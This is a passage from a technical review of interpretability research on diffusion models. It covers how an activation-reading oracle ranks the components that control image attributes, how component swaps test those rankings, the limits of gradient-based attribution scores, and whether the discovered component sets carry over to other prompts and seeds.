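Yamamoto and colleagues start from an attribute instead of a feature. They trained a language model, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), to answer questions about an image from the hidden activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 images. At step 6 of 28, DAO correctly answered 66.6% of questions about details that the prompt had left open, compared with 43.5% for a vision-language model given the picture decoded at that step.

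To find the components that control door colour, the researchers write two prompts that differ only in "red door" and "blue door", and generate both images from the same noise. They then ask DAO about the door at step 6 and compute

M = log-probability of "red" − log-probability of "blue".

A component's score estimates how much M would change if the component switched from its output for the blue door to its output for the red one:

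score = (red output − blue output) · average gradient of M.

The gradient measures how much M changes when each number in the component's output changes slightly, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The researchers compute the average by moving the network's input from the blue version to the red one in 32 steps. They score 1,375 components across blocks 0 to 20, including the feed-forward layers and the attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention layer. The final ranking averages the scores of 16 prompt pairs for each of five attributes: render style, saturation, wetness, door colour and main subject.

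They tested the rankings on 16 new pairs per attribute. For each pair, they generated the first image again, but replaced the outputs of the top-ranked components with those from the second image at all 28 steps. They counted a swap as successful if another AI model judged that the result had the second image's attribute and was still a coherent picture. For comparison, they tested components ranked by a vision-language model's answers about the picture decoded at step 6, and components chosen at random.

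| Components chosen by | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Vision-language model | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| DAO | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

The random choices included the same kinds of component, so DAO's advantage over them does not come from picking more feed-forward layers. Its lead over the vision-language model varied by attribute. With 32 components, DAO succeeded in 87.5% of pairs for render style, compared with 12.5% for the vision-language model, but both succeeded in 87.5% for door colour. The researchers used only pairs in which the attribute differed clearly between the two images, so the rates may be lower for subtler differences.

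Although 32 components are just 2.3% of the total, the edit can be large because a feed-forward layer counts as one component but adds to all 1,536 channels at every position. The feed-forward layer in block 0 ranked near the top for every attribute, so part of the success may come from components that affect images in general.

Yamamoto and colleagues checked this with a different kind of edit, training small weight changes in only eight components to produce a target attribute, such as a blue door. This succeeded in 34.4% of images with the components ranked highest for that attribute, 16.9% with those ranked highest for the main subject, and 8.1% with random ones. The rankings therefore contain some information specific to the attribute. But the swap test did not measure how much of the rest of the picture changed, so it cannot show that a set controls only one property.

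### Hybridization under other names

The swap is the same kind of operation as hybridization, which language model researchers usually call activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing" among its other names. Some researchers also use "activation patching" for edits that set values to zero, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes reserving the term for interchange interventions.

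Others have used it on images too. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) calls it a common way to find out what each layer of a diffusion model does, and *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) applies it to image classifiers.

The main difference from Besserve and colleagues' work is the choice of images. Two random faces differ in hair, pose, lighting and much else, and an influence map shows where any of these differences appears. If two images are instead generated from the same noise, with prompts that differ in only one phrase, they differ mostly in the attribute that phrase names and whatever changes with it. The mixed state is also probably less unusual, because the two runs are more alike.

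Naming the attribute also removes the need for a fixed region, which suits properties such as wetness and render style that can affect the whole picture. But the user must think of the attribute first, and DAO must be able to detect it in the activations. The resulting sets also overlap, so the components for wetness and those for saturation are not two separate modules. Besserve and colleagues, by contrast, assigned each channel to exactly one group.

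### Scores that only approximate a swap

Actually swapping every component would require generating an image for each one, so both methods use gradients to estimate the effects. The simplest form of this estimate is called attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of its error in language models to the nonlinear steps after the edited component. For example, if M is the square of a component's value and a swap raises that value from 1 to 2, M rises by 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimated rise is only 2.

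The errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects in a language model. *AtP* (2024) describes important components that receive low scores because their positive and negative effects cancel.

Averaging the gradient over 32 points, as Yamamoto and colleagues do, removes much of the error in the example of the square. But their average changes all components together, while a swap changes only some. Suppose that M is A × B, and that A and B are both 1 for a wet animal and 0 for a dry one. Each then gets a score of 0.5. Copying only the dry value of A into the wet image lowers M by 1, and copying only the wet value of A into the dry image doesn't change M, so the score is wrong in both cases. The score also concerns DAO's output at one step, not the finished image, so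 the swaps are much better evidence than the scores.

An attribution graph adds up exactly only while the attention weights and normalization scales stay fixed, but an edit to the real network changes them too. To see how much this matters, Mazur and colleagues removed single features from the original model and measured the effect on other features in the same graph. The median rank correlation with the graph's predictions was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for graphs of text features. The graphs therefore predict the order of the effects fairly well, but an individual arrow can be misleading. In graphs of image features, other features accounted for only 46% of the target's value on average, while another 30% came from transcoder errors and sources that the search did not follow.

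### Other prompts and other seeds

A set of components that works for one prompt may fail for another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. They compared the circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two names and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in seven neither did.

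Rai and colleagues also found that mixing two unrelated tasks can produce a single circuit that works for both, even though the model solves them in different ways. The same could happen with DAO's scores for render style because they average over seven styles, including anime, watercolour and pixel art. The top components might combine several sets that each matter for some styles.

Some evidence suggests that the sets in image generators carry over to new prompts. In the stop-sign study, the researchers settled on the four features before trying the five new prompts. Their totals imply that 71% to 79% of the images from those prompts had the requested colour, compared with 48% without an edit. Excluding the strawberry images, at least 107 of the other 120 were correct.

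The random seed can also matter. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph for blue contained stray red features on three of five seeds. Amplifying these features turned the cup red on those three seeds. On the other two, the same edit coloured the background and left the cup blue.

The choice of examples can also change which components rank highest. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores in a language model vary between inputs even when researchers compute them exactly, and that a cut-off amplifies the variation. If two components average 0.31 and 0.30 and only one can enter the set, a few different prompts can reverse the choice. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes such instability in a method that, like DAO's scoring, averages gradients between two inputs. Yamamoto and colleagues showed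 that their components work on new pairs, but did not report whether another 16 pairs would have produced the same ranking.
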